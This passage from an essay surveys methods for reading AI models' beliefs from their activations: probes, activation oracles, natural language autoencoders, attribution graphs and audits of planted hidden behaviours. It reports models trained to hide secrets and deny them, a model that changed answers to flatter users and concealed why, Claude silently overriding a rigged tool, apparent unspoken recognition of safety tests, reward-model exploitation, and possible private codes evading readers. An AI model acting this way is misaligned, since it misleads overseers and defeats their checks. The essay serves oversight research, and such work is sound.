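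For *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew exactly what the model ought to believe. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict sequences of symbols. One set of sequences came from a process that has three hidden states and may move between them at each step. Such a process is a Bayesian network in which the hidden state at each step influences the next hidden state and the symbol that appears.

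Someone who knew the network's tables could apply Bayes' theorem after each symbol to update the probabilities of the three states. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each posterior can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the posteriors for all possible sequences form a fractal. The transformer was given only the symbols, but when Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from its activations to the correct posteriors, the mapped points closely resembled the fractal. The match was better in transformers that predicted the symbols better.

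This is strong evidence that a network trained only to predict can learn to represent a Bayesian posterior. But the researchers had to supply the correct posteriors to find that representation, and nobody can calculate them for a model trained on much of the internet. If Harry fitted a probe to his own beliefs instead, he might find only the machine's record of what he believes.

Later events can sometimes supply the answers instead. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used probes to recover a well-calibrated confidence from a forecasting model whose stated probability distorts it. The probes also detected the influence of evidence that the model's written reasoning didn't mention, and showed that the forecast was largely settled before the reasoning began. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have missed both. This approach needs an outcome that can be observed later,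 so it works for elections and prices but not for a theft that leaves no trace.

Another option is a method that doesn't need known answers, such as contrast-consistent search, by Collin Burns and colleagues. It looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. But "what most people would say" also passes this test. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on datasets that reproduce three realistic difficulties. They also tested methods that train on easy questions in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. Combining methods sometimes helped, but no technique did well on all three difficulties.

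Beliefs read by probes are not coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked probe-based estimates against four inequalities that coherent beliefs would satisfy. At most 0.206 percent of cases satisfied all four, but this figure overstates the incoherence because the test allowed almost no rounding error and so counted near misses as failures. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) builds the rules of probability into its method and recovers more accurate probabilities than those the model writes. Only their accuracy is evidence, because the constraints make them coherent.

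Training a probe to detect deception requires examples known to be deceptive. The easiest way to get them is to tell a model to lie, but then the probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a more natural case. The model Qwen 3 32B changed its answer to match a user's stated preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the preference. A probe distinguished the influenced answers from the others with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers tested the probe on the same examples they had used to train it, so even this modest score is probably too high.

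### Planting a secret

Researchers can also train a model to hold a particular belief, so that they know the right answer when they try to read it out. Similarly, one can alter a table in a Bayesian network and check whether the explanation reveals the change. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of models to use a secret and deny having it. One gives hints about a word but never says it, as in the game Taboo. Another obeys an instruction written in code without revealing the instruction. The third answers as though it knows the user's gender, but denies knowing it. Each model did well on a task that required its secret, so the training had worked.

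A smaller language model then acted as auditor. It read a conversation with the secret-keeper, along with the output of one tool, and guessed the secret. The best tools, such as prefill attacks, didn't look inside the model. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the secret-keeper's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets it continue. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. They did much worse on Taboo, where training had strongly suppressed the secret English word, but improved when the prompt asked for the word in another language.

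Cywiński and colleagues also gave the auditor information from the activations. The logit lens shows which words the model would favour if its calculation stopped at a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many features, few of which are active at once, and people or language models label these features. Both tools usually helped the auditor, but less than prefill attacks did. A model may be able to refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment.

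Testing a method on planted secrets can make it look better than it is. In an earlier version of the experiment, the training data for two of the secrets contained no unrelated conversations. These secrets left traces throughout the activations, which made the internal methods unrealistically effective. The final version used ten unrelated examples for every example about the secret.

A planted belief may also be shallow. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies planting false facts by training a model on invented documents. It finds that the documents need to agree with one another and state the fact directly, but that looking credible matters much less. Other researchers trained models on facts about 100 invented people. The models correctly answered more than 80 percent of open questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. If a method fails to find a planted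 fact, the model may not have held it firmly enough to count as a belief.

### Models that answer questions about activations

The nearest thing to ARC's reporter is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 as LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models, called oracles, on about a million examples of several kinds. To use an oracle, a researcher runs the target model on some text and records its activations. The researcher then gives the oracle a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, and adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders, and the oracle answers in words.

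The training questions had known answers, such as which words came just before the recorded activations or what instructions the target model had received. None of the training activations came from a model with a planted secret. Even so, the oracle found the Taboo word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier internal method. It found the coded instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier one. For the invented people, oracles for open models got about 14 percent of the facts right, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 percent.

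An overseer who doesn't know the secret has to decide whether to believe the oracle. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on the Taboo task and found them right 17 to 65 percent of the time. Asking an oracle for its confidence was useless. For a model with the secret word "blue", one oracle stated 100 percent confidence both when it was right and when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared worked much better, giving 75 percent for the right answer and 10 percent for the wrong one. Having the oracle score each of the 20 possible words worked best, but a real overseer rarely has a list that is sure to include the secret.

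An oracle can answer correctly without getting anything from the activations that isn't already in the text. Much of its training is recovering nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text the target model was reading and answer from that. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tests for this with pairs of problems that are identical except that one lacks a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the target model's responses to both versions. They took activations from each phrase and asked the oracle whether information was missing.

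The words were the same, but the model had read different problems. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported that information was missing 59 percent of the time when nothing was. A direct translator would have told the two situations apart, as with the microphone in Harry's house, but the oracle behaved much more like a human simulator.

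The oracle's own knowledge can also be mistaken for a reading of the target model. The same researchers studied questions about Chinese politics that Qwen models avoid answering truthfully. The oracle seemed to reveal information that the target model withheld, but it sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. It was a modified copy of the same model, and its training had apparently weakened the censorship. Running the oracle without activations should therefore be a standard control.

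Some results are better. When the researchers nudged a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected it before another language model could find any change in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a significant improvement on a test that uses the same words in different contexts, which earlier oracles had failed. But further training can also harm an oracle. *When activation oracles learn not to read* found that an oracle fine-tuned on one concept could stop reporting it, even though an ordinary oracle still recovered it. The failing oracle was usually confident, so its confidence would not have warned an overseer.

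### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activations

Sevilla tested factor arguments by rebuilding the Bayesian network's posterior from them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to train language models. One copy of a model describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so nobody has to know what the activation means.

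The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 means that the rebuilt activations are no better than always guessing the average and 1 means a perfect match. The reward doesn't require the description to be readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code, as in ARC's counterexample where a reporter uses its answers to send messages. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

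The descriptions still contain many false details. For a passage about Korean history, the autoencoder named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they came up at several positions in the text. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims to trust. These checks only cover claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

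Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get around this when they studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests. The descriptions of its activations contained remarks such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" where its written reasoning expressed no suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this awareness on 26 percent of the problems in a well-known coding test and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. The signs became rarer, or at least no more common, when the researchers made the tests more realistic. They also became more common when the researchers pushed the activations towards a state associated with being tested, and rarer when they pushed them away from it.

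*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that none of these checks shows that the model believes it is being tested, because a state that represents an artificial prompt, or the usual format of a test, would change in the same way. This is a good objection. In the sneeze network, belief in a cat and belief in an allergy also rise and fall together, and someone who sees only one of these variables, unlabelled, might mistake it for the other. To tell which of several things a model's state represents, one has to find a case where they should differ, such as a real user's request in the format of a test.

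Editing a description gives more direct evidence that the model uses the information in it. In one experiment, the instructions rewarded even numbers, and Claude answered with an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. In a similar experiment, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

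The planted test for autoencoders used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored it, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time without it. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive, and an overseer wouldn't know which layer to choose for a new model.

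Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for knowledge that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text, so the descriptions did bring out latent knowledge. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. An overseer with access to a stronger model may therefore find it easier to have that model read the text. Descriptions would be most valuable when no stronger model exists, but they are also hardest to check in that case.

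All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved at first, but with longer training the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model solved mathematics problems, even as the reconstruction continued to improve. Rewarding accurate claims about the text reduced the number of false ones, but doing so for too long made the descriptions vague, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong.

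### Tracing influence between features

Attribution graphs resemble the chains that INSITE and BANTER selected. They trace an output, such as the next word, back to the internal features that contributed to it, and trace those back to earlier features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the tracing takes place in a replacement model, which uses labelled features in place of the original model's activations and treats their effects as simple sums. It also holds fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on at each step.

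A full graph is far too large to read. *ADAG* (2026) describes a program that scores every internal unit by its effect on the output and keeps only those above a threshold. The program then groups units that play similar roles and describes each group. Many graphs also contain error nodes, because the features never reproduce the original model exactly. These nodes carry whatever the features failed to reproduce, as *DifFRACT* (2026) explains for a model that generates images.

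Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph to check what an autoencoder had suggested. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before it used the tool. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" from the original problem outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. An overseer can learn from this why the model ignored the tool, as Harry can learn from a chain why the barking matters.

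Graphs also have the weaknesses of chains. Applying a threshold to each unit can hide many small effects that together decide the result, like the seven minor symptoms that outweighed a blood test. Holding attention fixed can also hide what an influence depends on. In Harry's case, a graph that treats the open routes as given could show that the barking influences the cold but leave out that this influence depends on the paw marks.

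The graphs' coverage is also narrow. Each graph explains one output for one piece of text, so *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) has to build a new one for every reasoning step. *CodeCircuit* (2026) traces at most ten possible next tokens, aiming to include 95 percent of the probability. It keeps no more than 8,192 features and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, although its model has only about 2 billion parameters. The 95 percent refers only to the output probability. The share of the computation that the graph explains could be far lower if much of the influence passes through error nodes or features below the threshold.

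### Do the reports help anyone judge a model?

In *AuditBench*, the largest test with planted behaviour, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI agent could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses at the behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
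|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Having it write many varied user messages | 53.2% |
| Starting its replies in many varied ways | 51.6% |
| Pushing its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only with text. Tools that use activations helped on some of the easier models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations instead of documents about it. Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent didn't use it or couldn't separate it from noise. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and there was no greater penalty for making ten guesses than for making one, so the success rates don't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

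Behaviour that nobody planted is harder to explain. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected strange behaviour from ordinary use and found causes by editing the prompts. For instance, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. They then gave an AI agent the original conversation and asked it whether a particular edit would change the behaviour.

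Activation oracles, autoencoders and labelled features did not improve the agent's predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases. Such output is like a display with bars for the paw marks, the dog and the cold but no arrows between them. The study did not test attribution graphs, which are meant to show these connections.

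The auditor in all these tests was an AI model. There is very little evidence on whether such reports help human overseers judge a model better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the needed measure as how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour in new cases with an explanation than without one. Asking people the question about Ann would measure this for the sneeze network.

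The closest human experiments concern simpler reports. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people used an AI's verdict, along with information about its accuracy and confidence, to judge whether statements were deceptive. People helped by an AI that was 90 percent accurate were right only 76 percent of the time, because they overruled it too often. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments in which an AI helped people classify texts. How much the explanations could add to what people could already do alone varied greatly between tasks, so the paper recommends testing people without explanations first.

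One of those experiments also highlighted random words, to test whether real highlights did any better. A study of overseers could use the same control. One group would read descriptions of the model's activations, another would read descriptions taken from an unrelated model, and a third would read only the conversation. Half the models should have no hidden behaviour, so the researchers can count false accusations as well as successes.
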